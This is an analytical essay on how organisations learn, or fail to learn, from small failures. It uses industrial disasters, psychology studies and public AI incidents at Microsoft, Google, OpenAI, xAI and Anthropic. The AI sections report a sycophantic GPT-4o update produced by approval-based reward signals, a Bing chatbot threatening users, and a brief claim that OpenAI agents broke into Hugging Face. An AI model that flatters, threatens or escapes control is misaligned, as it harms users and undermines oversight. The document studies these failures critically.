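Mines with more small failures had more deaths afterwards. This is good evidence that some small failures share causes with large ones, though Yorio and Moore did not examine causes. It does not support the idea that small failures make an organisation safer. The operators of some of these mines may have learned a great deal and still had dangerous mines because of the rock, but a long list of incidents is not a sign of valuable practice.

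Yorio and Moore conclude that a mine that reduces small events should expect fewer deaths, but by an unknown proportion. Anyone deciding how far to rely on mishaps needs to know that proportion.

### Texas City

BP's Texas City refinery is the best-known case of a company watching the wrong small failures. On 23 March 2005, workers there were restarting a processing unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a tower without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

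The refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries at the time. BP then formed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel based its analysis on the distinction between personal safety and process safety (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, excess pressure, corrosion and similar conditions, which can lead to fires, explosions and the release of dangerous materials.

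BP had emphasised personal safety and greatly improved it, but mistakenly took the falling injury rate as evidence that process safety was acceptable too. Handrails and careful driving reduce injuries without making a pressure gauge more reliable. The federal workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. An AI developer could repeat the error by treating a fall in offensive chatbot replies as a sign that its agents will stay within their limits.

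Texas City also had many relevant warnings. Several incidents had shown that it was unsafe for its blowdown drums, which receive liquid and vapour in an emergency, to vent straight into the air. In 1992 the regulator cited the refinery for a similar drum, then withdrew the citation in a settlement. Amoco, the owner at the time, replaced the unit's drum and stack with similar equipment in 1997. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the system to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour, but the company chose a cheaper option.

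The Baker panel found the same weakness in how BP handled near misses generally. BP's investigations often failed to reach root causes, so its corrections tended to address immediate or superficial causes, and auditors kept finding the same problems. BP could also have identified many of the deficiencies from incidents at its plant in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000. So BP learned too little from small failures related to explosions, even though it learned from others.

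### A calculation with two causes

Suppose an AI system has 1,000 small failures a year, from two causes. Cause A produces 950 of them and 10 per cent of the risk of a major failure. Cause B produces the other 50 and 90 per cent of that risk. If the developer eliminates cause A, small failures fall by 95 per cent, and anyone who follows the news about the system will think it has become much safer, but the risk of a major failure has fallen by only 10 per cent.

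If the developer had eliminated cause B instead, small failures would have fallen by 5 per cent, which few users would notice, and major risk would have fallen by 90 per cent. A team that works through complaints in order of frequency will fix cause A first. Electricity was much like cause B in the 1980 accident figures, because it caused very few of the lesser injuries.

The general version is:

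*remaining risk = P(1 − s·f)*

Here *P* is the probability, before the developer learns anything, of a major failure over some period, *s* is the share of that risk whose causes also show up in small failures, and *f* is the fraction of that share that the developer removes. If *s* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.6, the developer removes 60 per cent of half the risk, so the risk falls by 30 per cent.

In the example, both causes show up in small failures, so *s* is 1. Removing only cause A makes *f* equal to 0.1, which leaves 0.9*P*. If cause B had produced no small failures, *s* would be 0.1, and a developer that removed every visible cause would also end up at 0.9*P*. In the first case, the developer needs to choose better among the failures it has already seen. In the second, more work on mishaps won't help, so it has to look for cause B in other ways, such as deliberately trying to make the system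 fail.

The formula helps explain the mixed evidence. The rockfalls in mines suggest that *s* can be substantial when small and large failures involve the same hazard. At the Texas City refinery, *s* was probably close to zero for the injury rate. It was high for the blowdown incidents, but *f* was low because nobody replaced the equipment with a safe design. Airlines probably had the same problem with near misses that looked harmless. The medical device study measured only the end result, so it can't show whether minor recalls had different causes from serious ones or whether companies failed to act on shared causes.

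The value of *s* also depends on how deeply the developer looks for causes. A harmless bug adds nothing to *s*, but the weak testing that let the bug through may add a lot. Deeper causes are usually harder to remove, though, so *f* may fall as *s* rises.

The calculation assumes that a fix creates no new dangers and that the developer keeps using the system as before. The second assumption is doubtful, since a product that has stopped failing in public will tend to attract more users and harder tasks. If major risk grows in proportion to use, just over 11 per cent more use would cancel the benefit of removing cause A. The formula also leaves out the response claim, which none of these studies measures.

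### Lessons that wear off

Even a successful correction may not last until the developer needs it. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), the management scholars Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler tested whether companies swing between periods of learning and forgetting. They studied 146 drug companies, a third of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, as Polidoro recounts in Avnet's *Never Again…*.

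After a serious error, a company ran larger clinical trials and published more articles about the results, but applied for significantly fewer patents. Serious errors therefore push companies towards safety and away from goals such as innovation and efficiency, which gives them a reason to return to those goals later. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* describes how the media move on and early success in preventing a similar failure creates a false sense of security. New products and cost cuts then start to seem more urgent. UT Austin (2016) also attributes forgetting to staff turnover, reorganisation, investor pressure and new leaders.

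The study concerns serious errors, so it does not show how long the lessons of small ones last. Those lessons could plausibly fade faster, because a minor mishap brings less outside pressure and costs the company less. *f* should therefore describe the corrections still in place when a major failure threatens, which may be far fewer than were in place a month after the mishap. In the earlier example, if half of the corrections had lapsed before the major failure threatened, the risk would fall by 15 per cent instead of 30.

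A company with a strong focus on safety may learn less from failure because it has fewer errors. Liu and Triantis found this in a computer simulation, described in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. In their model, a company's knowledge grows when its attention to safety is high and decays when attention drops, and serious errors restore attention. The result follows from these assumptions and involves no new data, and a real company could also keep its attention up through drills, audits or other companies' accidents.

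## Why do small failures so often end in a patch?

After many small failures, someone fixes the immediate problem and work goes on without anyone learning much. Research in hospitals, laboratories and spaceflight offers four explanations, none of which requires anyone to be lazy or dishonest: staff work around faults, people wrongly conclude they are safe because they came through unharmed, they get used to warnings, and they stop paying attention to news of their own failures because it is unpleasant.

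### Working around the fault

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for a total of 239 hours. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so the results probably make hospitals in general look better than they are.

They counted 194 failures, about one every 75 minutes. Only 28 were errors, meaning tasks that somebody did wrongly or needlessly. The other 166 were problems that got in the way of the work, such as broken equipment and missing medicines or information.

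One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and nobody in charge of the supply heard about the shortage. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving also addresses the cause. Because nurses have so little spare time, the researchers counted even drawing attention to the problem as second-order, yet only 7 per cent of responses qualified.

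In one of these rare cases, an inexperienced nurse moved a sleeping child to the cancer ward in a specialised intensive-care bed, which the ward then had to send back. A nurse on the ward rang the other unit's manager to explain the mistake so that it would not happen again. She began by saying, "I don't want to get anyone in trouble."

Most of the problems were simple, and the nurses were committed. Nine of the ten followed for a full shift stayed afterwards without pay, for 45 minutes on average. Tucker and Edmondson blame the workarounds on three things that hospitals usually regard as strengths. Nurses took personal responsibility for whatever came up, units ran with no slack, and managers had stepped back to let staff run their own work. Seven of the nine nurses asked about it felt gratified when they got round an obstacle. Workarounds also took up 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift,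 leaving even less time to look into causes.

A workaround can be the sensible choice for the person who makes it. Suppose a nurse loses five minutes a month to a linen shortage, and trying to fix the cause would take her an hour and succeed half the time. She would spend an hour to save an expected 30 minutes over a year. If 20 nurses have the same problem, the expected saving for the unit is ten hours. Patches at an AI company may persist for a similar reason. The team that handles a complaint does the work of a deep investigation, while other teams and later models get much of the benefit.

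No organisation can investigate everything, and some faults deserve only a quick fix. But a nurse could have met the researchers' standard just by telling the laundry about the problem. The researchers followed nurses rather than problems, so they could have missed a complaint that someone raised at a later meeting. Software engineers also tend to keep better records of faults than a nurse on a busy ward can, so their workarounds should be easier to find afterwards.

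### Taking survival for safety

Unlike the nurse without linen, people who have a near miss may not know that anything was wrong. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the successful manager and the one who had a near miss similarly, but gave the one who failed significantly different ratings. An organisation that judges its managers this way has little reason to ask those who had a near miss what nearly went wrong.

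In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one, participants ran a simulated rover and had estimates of possible damage to its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but only some also got a paragraph about earlier near misses. Across these experiments, people with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option.

They felt safer even when their estimate of the probability of failure had not fallen. A safety review that collects only probability estimates from staff could therefore miss the change, because staff might become more willing to take risks without changing their estimates.

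A run without disaster is some evidence of safety, but usually less than it feels like. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a rocket's chance of disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 per launch. After 24 launches without a disaster, as many as the space shuttle had before Challenger, the probability that the risk is 1 in 100 falls only from 50 to about 45 per cent.

A near miss should often raise the estimate of risk, but people who count it as a success lower theirs. If a damaged part is five times as likely to turn up in the more dangerous of two types of rocket, a single launch that returns with one should raise the probability that the rocket is the more dangerous type from 50 to about 83 per cent, even though nobody was hurt.

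The effect also appears with hurricanes. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) describes an experiment in which people who read about an earlier, harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who had no such information. They were more optimistic, but their general willingness to take risks had not changed. The effect did not appear when the description of the near miss included something conspicuously bad.

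People can see the same near miss as a disaster they avoided or as one that almost happened. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable", and only the second view encourages precautions. Similarly, airlines improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious. A public AI mishap usually comes with vivid evidence of what went wrong, so it may prompt more care than an incident that an automatic check stops inside the company.

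Behaviour in real storms suggests some caution about these experiments. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed the state, and Hurricane Fran threatened the coast later that year. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found that the needless evacuations for Bertha only slightly affected people's decisions about Fran. People may weigh a warning more carefully when their own homes are at risk than when they read about an imaginary storm.

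### How a warning becomes normal

One harmless near miss can make people bolder, and a series of them can change what an organisation counts as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) draws on her account.

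The shuttle's solid rocket boosters relied on seals called O-rings. In the years before the accident, engineers found that hot gas was eroding some of them, and they documented the damage openly. But people took each safe return as evidence that the boosters were safe to fly, and they gradually came to interpret the erosion differently.

The launch schedule had slipped several times, and the pressure to fly reversed the burden of proof. Engineers at first had to show that a launch was safe, but later anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe. That is much harder to show when earlier flights have survived the same kind of damage.

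On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's boosters, argued in an emergency teleconference with NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the boosters' O-rings could fail. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

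Safe flights in milder weather were poor evidence about a launch in freezing conditions, but they still made the launch easier to approve. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it treats one model's harmless record as proof that a more capable model will be safe.

Vaughan argued that the managers were experienced people who sincerely believed the launch was safe, and that they had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. In her account, their belief rested on information and habits of thought they got from the organisation. If she is right, replacing the managers would not have been enough, because their successors would have inherited the same precedents.

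According to NASA (2013), its human spaceflight programme restored a focus on safety for a number of years after the disaster, while the cost-cutters turned their attention to robotic craft. But that focus did not last, and NASA did little after insulation damaged a booster on the Atlantis mission. In 2003 it lost Columbia to the same hazard.

However, normalisation does not seem inevitable. Peter Madsen, who co-wrote the studies of rockets and airline near misses, also examined in-flight anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that people at NASA were less likely to report near misses when the safety climate was weak. Reporting improved when leaders put safety ahead of other goals and stressed the project's importance. This evidence is useful because it compares good and bad periods at one organisation,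 although recognising a near miss is only the first step in fixing its cause.

### Failure feedback that people tune out

Workarounds and normalisation build up in organisations, but individuals may also stop paying attention as soon as they learn they have failed. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach tested this in *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), which reports five studies with 1,674 participants in total.

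In one version of a simple guessing game, the participants saw two symbols from an invented script and guessed which one stood for an animal. The researchers told some players they were right and others they were wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, either message revealed the correct one. Players then took a test on the same symbols with the questions reversed, for example asking which one stood for an object that does not move.

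People told they were wrong learned less than people told they were right. *You Think Failure is Hard?*, a later review by the same two psychologists, describes an especially stark case in which more than 300 telemarketers answered questions about customer service, their own line of work. Those who got failure feedback did no better on the test than if they had guessed. In other versions of the experiment, the gap remained even when the bonus for learning was 900 per cent larger than the payment for taking part.

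Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think that failure threatens people's self-esteem, so people stop paying attention. As evidence, players who received failure feedback also remembered fewer of their own answers. Players who watched someone else's game learned as much from that person's failures as from the successes. Similarly, the surgeons in Massachusetts had better results after their colleagues' failures and worse results after their own.

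In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) suspected that the game left out things that help people learn from failure at work. They ran two experiments, each with 260 people, and registered their plans in advance. In the first, half the players could earn 50 cents for each correct test answer. The other half started with the full sum and lost 50 cents for each wrong answer, so the payments were identical and only the wording differed. In the second, half the players also saw the correct answer spelled out after each guess. The table shows average test scores; guessing would give 50 per cent.

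| Condition | Score after failure feedback | Score after success feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Money to gain | 52% | 88% |
| Same money to lose | 70% | 79% |
| Correct answer not spelled out | 62% | 86% |
| Correct answer spelled out | 75% | 85% |

The effect appeared clearly in both repeats of the original set-up. Wording the payment as a loss shrank the gap by about three-quarters, and spelling out the answer shrank it by more than half. Keith and colleagues write that the effect "disappeared", which slightly overstates the result. The remaining gaps of nine and ten points were not statistically significant, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of this size. Part of the reduction from the loss wording came from lower scores among people who had succeeded. In the second experiment, the reduction from spelling out the answer was statistically significant only after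 the researchers adjusted for participants' attitudes and temperament.

People did not learn more from failure than from success in any condition, so these results don't support the popular belief that they do. A guessing game is a poor model of a failed project, though. The players had no way of knowing the answers, so they had little reason to feel they should have known better.

This mechanism is probably the weakest of the four for public AI mishaps. A company that has embarrassed itself stands to lose customers and reputation, and the loss framing suggests that this will hold people's attention. But developers often lack the other thing that helped, an explanation of the cause, because a bad output rarely comes with one. People may also be more inclined to look away from the decision behind a mishap, such as releasing a model too early, than from the output itself. Most engineers can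 discuss a faulty filter without embarrassment, but the executive who approved the release may find that decision harder to discuss. That would favour patches, which fix the output without anyone having to revisit the decision.

### Do AI companies show the same drift?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are already drifting towards failure in the way NASA did. They identify four organisational mechanisms, which partly overlap with the psychological ones above, and offer evidence of each in AI development:

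- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, and shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution. The evidence is competition among a handful of leading companies, and between the United States and China.
- False assurance from prior success treats the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Barkett and colleagues say that companies read good test scores and uneventful releases this way, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards as models improve.
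- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from reaching the people who could act on them, simply because work is divided among teams and levels. The main evidence is that several safety researchers have left AI companies and complained publicly that products came before safety.
- Erosion of independent oversight happens as regulators and companies grow closer. AI companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

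The evidence for these four claims varies widely. The last is well supported as a description, since anyone can check who writes and enforces a company's safety policy. But this is evidence that oversight is weak, not that it has eroded, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance "embryonic". Competition between the companies is just as clear. The stronger claim, that the burden of proof has already shifted as it did at NASA, rests on four cited works, three of which date from 2014 to 2018, before ChatGPT existed.

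The claim about false assurance matters most for learning from mishaps. It concerns what people inside the companies conclude from a release without incident, which can't be determined from test scores and release histories. Barkett and colleagues also cite the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but an escape does not show that staff had come to accept earlier ones, and OpenAI's pause of its experimental model that year is slight evidence that they had not. The departures are stronger evidence, since some of the researchers who left described standards slipping from the inside. However, staff who felt that managers listened to them had less reason to leave and speak out.

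The historical half of the argument rests on three disasters, including Challenger and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators at Three Mile Island had grown used to handling minor anomalies informally, much as the nurses did. They could not practically treat every anomaly as a possible crisis. When a relief valve stuck open, they faced a combination of faults that their training had not covered.

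The third case, the Boeing 737 MAX, began with something close to a patch. Larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing compensated with software that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. Faulty sensor data led to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

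All three cases ended badly, so they can't show how often organisations with the four mechanisms avoid disaster. Suppose that ten of 1,000 organisations had a disaster, and that all ten had the mechanisms. If only 50 of the 1,000 had the mechanisms, one in five of those 50 had a disaster, and the mechanisms are an urgent warning. If 900 had them, the figure is one in 90, and the mechanisms mostly describe ordinary working life. Someone who studied only the ten disasters couldn't tell which of these was true.

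Barkett and colleagues partly concede this. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and write that the cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every industry it covered, including aviation, rail and nuclear power. This suggests that the dynamics are real and common, but it is weak evidence that they predict disaster, because organisations in these industries go for long periods without one.

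The comparison with NASA is also imperfect. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal variation, so AI developers could drift further before anyone notices. But AI developers also employ large safety teams and talk about these risks far more than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough while the organisational structure stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

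They conclude only that researchers' departures and repeated revisions to safety policies are consistent with normalisation, but also with companies learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they propose looking at when companies revise their policies and in which direction. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and keep or strengthen its limits, whereas if it is drifting, they should follow competitors' moves and loosen those limits. The timing may be hard to interpret, since a rival's new model brings competitive pressure and new information about risk on the same day, but the direction should be clearer.

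## What did AI companies change after public mishaps?

How AI companies responded to particular mishaps is better evidence of learning than their general resemblance to NASA. For each mishap, one can ask what went wrong, what cause the company named, what it changed, and whether a related failure followed. Companies usually publish their own answers to the first three questions. The last question matters most, because a company can announce excellent changes and then fail in the same way, but outsiders often have to answer it from news reports and lawsuits.

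### Early cases at Microsoft and Google

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, declared its love for a New York Times journalist and threatened other users. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and capped them at five exchanges. The cap came quickly and probably worked, but it only kept users away from the conditions that produced the behaviour, and Microsoft soon began to loosen it. A year later the chatbot, by then called Copilot, again gave some users hostile replies, which Microsoft blamed on prompts written to get past its safety systems.

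In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse groups when users asked for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where that was clearly wrong. Google then stopped Gemini from drawing people and restored the feature about six months later with a new image model.

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. Google traced the advice to satire and joking forum posts and made more than a dozen changes, including limits on such sources. In January 2026, it removed some health summaries after The Guardian reported that they were misleading.

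The Gemini and AI Overviews faults have little in common technically. If they share a cause, it is probably how Google tested products before release, but in public Google mainly explained what was wrong with each product.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

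OpenAI staff watched the release over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model). On Monday they began moving all users back to the earlier version, which took about a day. This was quick for a product with 500 million weekly users, and it gives the response claim some support. But going back was the easiest kind of response, since OpenAI had a recent version to return to.

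OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called this explanation "paper thin". OpenAI published a much fuller account on 2 May.

OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

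None of the tests that OpenAI ran before launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems. The standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Users will tend to approve of a model trained to win approval, whether or not its answers are good.

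Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers were rather like the Challenger engineers, who also had a suspicion they could not quantify when other results looked reassuring.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had dealt mostly with harm from malicious users. OpenAI also admitted it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

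In Argyris's terms, adding a sycophancy test is single-loop learning. Changing what can stop a launch is closer to double-loop learning, and could catch faults unrelated to sycophancy.

The later record is mixed. OpenAI reported that on prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the rate of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent with GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. This is good evidence that it reduced the fault the public had seen. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users complained that they missed the older model. OpenAI had learned to distrust users' approval, but it still had a commercial reason to please them, and it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026.

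The lawsuits suggest that the April update worsened an existing problem. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking over several months. OpenAI denies responsibility. If the allegations are true, the rollback returned users to a model that already had a similar but more dangerous fault. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* likewise cites accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had been reinforcing for some time and the update made much worse.

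OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Microsoft had given a similar explanation two and a half years earlier for problems with its Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology. The two faults may differ in detail, but OpenAI does not seem to have learned much from the earlier one.

### Four Grok failures in a year

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* reports that Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed a rogue employee who had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

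On 14 May somebody changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change was unauthorised and violated its policies and core values. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit had got around xAI's review process.

By the company's own account, one person had twice in three months been able to give a public chatbot political instructions without effective review, which is a clear recurrence. Undoing the February edit did not fix the weakness that allowed it. Blaming a rogue employee may have been accurate, but it explains only who made the change, and a company that stops there has no reason to ask why the change was so easy to make.

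xAI's response in May went further. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team that would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed a code update rather than a rogue employee. It said the update, which was separate from the underlying model, had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok too responsive to posts on X, including extremist ones. The instructions involved had encouraged Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people. xAI removed the code and published a new prompt.

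In all three incidents, a few lines of text could transform Grok's behaviour in front of X's users before anyone had properly tested the result. xAI's May safeguards fixed a narrower version of that problem. They were designed to stop unauthorised changes, but reviewers could still approve a bad instruction.

To keep one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week, the monitoring team xAI promised would need at least five people working 40 hours each. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents described in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). xAI may have staffed its monitoring separately, but if it did not, it cannot have kept the promise for most of that year.

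Publishing Grok's prompts had a more visible effect. It helped others work out why Grok failed, though it did not stop the failures. In July, journalists could read an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and in November 2026 Virginia used published prompt material as evidence in a lawsuit against Musk's companies.

### The sexualised images

The fourth failure did far more harm than the others. xAI launched Grok's image tool in July 2025 and let all users generate and edit images in December. People used it to undress women and children in photographs. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, cited researchers who had counted over 6,000 sexualised images an hour at one point. The harm to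 the people in those pictures was neither limited nor easy to reverse, so this was closer to a major failure than a mishap.

The earlier Grok incidents seem to have done little to prevent it. They concerned political text, so a lesson about prompts would not have applied, but xAI could have applied the broader lesson that it should try to misuse a feature before giving it to everyone. According to the law firm MLT Aikins' *What the OPC’s Grok decision means for your organization*, xAI finished its privacy assessment of the image tool only in March 2026, eight months after launch, and Canadian investigators found that it still did not accurately reflect the risks.

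X itself appears to have made the same oversight. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

The companies first stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images, which Virginia says "simply made that generation profitable", as quoted in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). By 15 January X had told Ofcom, the British media regulator, that it had measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images (Ofcom, 2026). By June the companies had added other safeguards and begun searching their platforms for such images to remove.

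These steps evidently did not end the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June. Some of those images may predate the restrictions, so Wired's finding is better evidence of poor removal than of poor prevention. But guides to bypassing the restrictions were also circulating openly.

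Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026. Virginia alleges that X misled the public in January about its changes, because people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. If so, the fix covered only the place where the scandal had been most visible. The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics" and that people who create such material should face prosecution.

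Virginia also argues that the weak safeguards were deliberate, pointing to a "spicy mode" for producing nudity and instructions for Grok to assume good intent. If that is right, asking what xAI learned from its error is misleading. Organisations learn from outcomes they regard as failures, and a company that got the product it wanted may learn only where the legal and political limits are.

Regulators have pushed for more than quick fixes, with partial success. Canada's privacy commissioner, Dufresne, asked the companies behind Grok to suspend its image tool until they had proper safeguards, and they refused. They agreed to give him quarterly reports and independent audits, with evidence that the safeguards work, until they have fully resolved the problem (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*,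 2026).

In Britain, a quick fix may have reduced the pressure on X to make deeper changes. While investigating X, Ofcom found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes reach pornography, a problem unrelated to the Grok reports. X fixed it immediately. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator then stopped pursuing, for the time being, whether X had properly assessed the risks to children. That question matters because one would look to X's risk assessments for the cause of the next failure. Ofcom still had sensible reasons to drop it, since a narrower case moves faster, and it is continuing to investigate X's handling of illegal content.

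### Two rounds of trouble with Claude

Anthropic's mishaps with its Claude models did much less harm, but they allow a closer comparison because the company published detailed accounts of two similar episodes about seven months apart.

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers worse for some users. One sent requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model at first, but a routine change made it more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent. Another put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

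Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the third issue developed. A language model writes by calculating how likely each possible next token (a word or part of one) is and then choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they deployed a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that it had hidden for eight months, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens that sometimes gave completely wrong results. The newspaper's new financial system had similarly hidden its managers' harder problems.

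Anthropic's tests had missed the decline in Claude's performance, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Users had been complaining since early August, but the company found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It promised more sensitive tests, continuous checks on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints.

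In March and April 2026, quality fell again for new reasons, this time in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. A bug then made Claude forget its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Finally, an instruction to keep answers short made Claude write worse code.

The table shows how long each fault lasted before the first fix, using the dates Anthropic gave.

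| Fault | Began | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Likeliest token dropped | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Forgotten reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

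These times show no clear improvement, but six faults are too few to detect a trend, and they were not equally hard to fix. Anthropic had lowered the default deliberately and explained the choice to users, so that delay came from reconsidering a decision rather than finding a bug.

Although the earlier bugs did not come back, the weakness in Anthropic's checks remained and let new faults through. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic wrote that early complaints had again been hard to tell from normal variation, and that neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product had reproduced the problems at first. The forgetting bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Weeks of testing had found no problem with the instruction to be brief, and only a broader set of tests, run during the investigation, revealed a 3 per cent drop on one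 measure.

There is one sign that the earlier work may have helped. The 2025 bugs were in the infrastructure that runs the models, and in 2026 Anthropic could immediately confirm that this layer was unaffected, which narrowed the search. Anthropic does not say whether the checks it promised in 2025 made this possible, but a quick confirmation is what one would expect if they had. In that case, the lesson would have helped with new faults in the same infrastructure, but not with faults in the product built on top of it.

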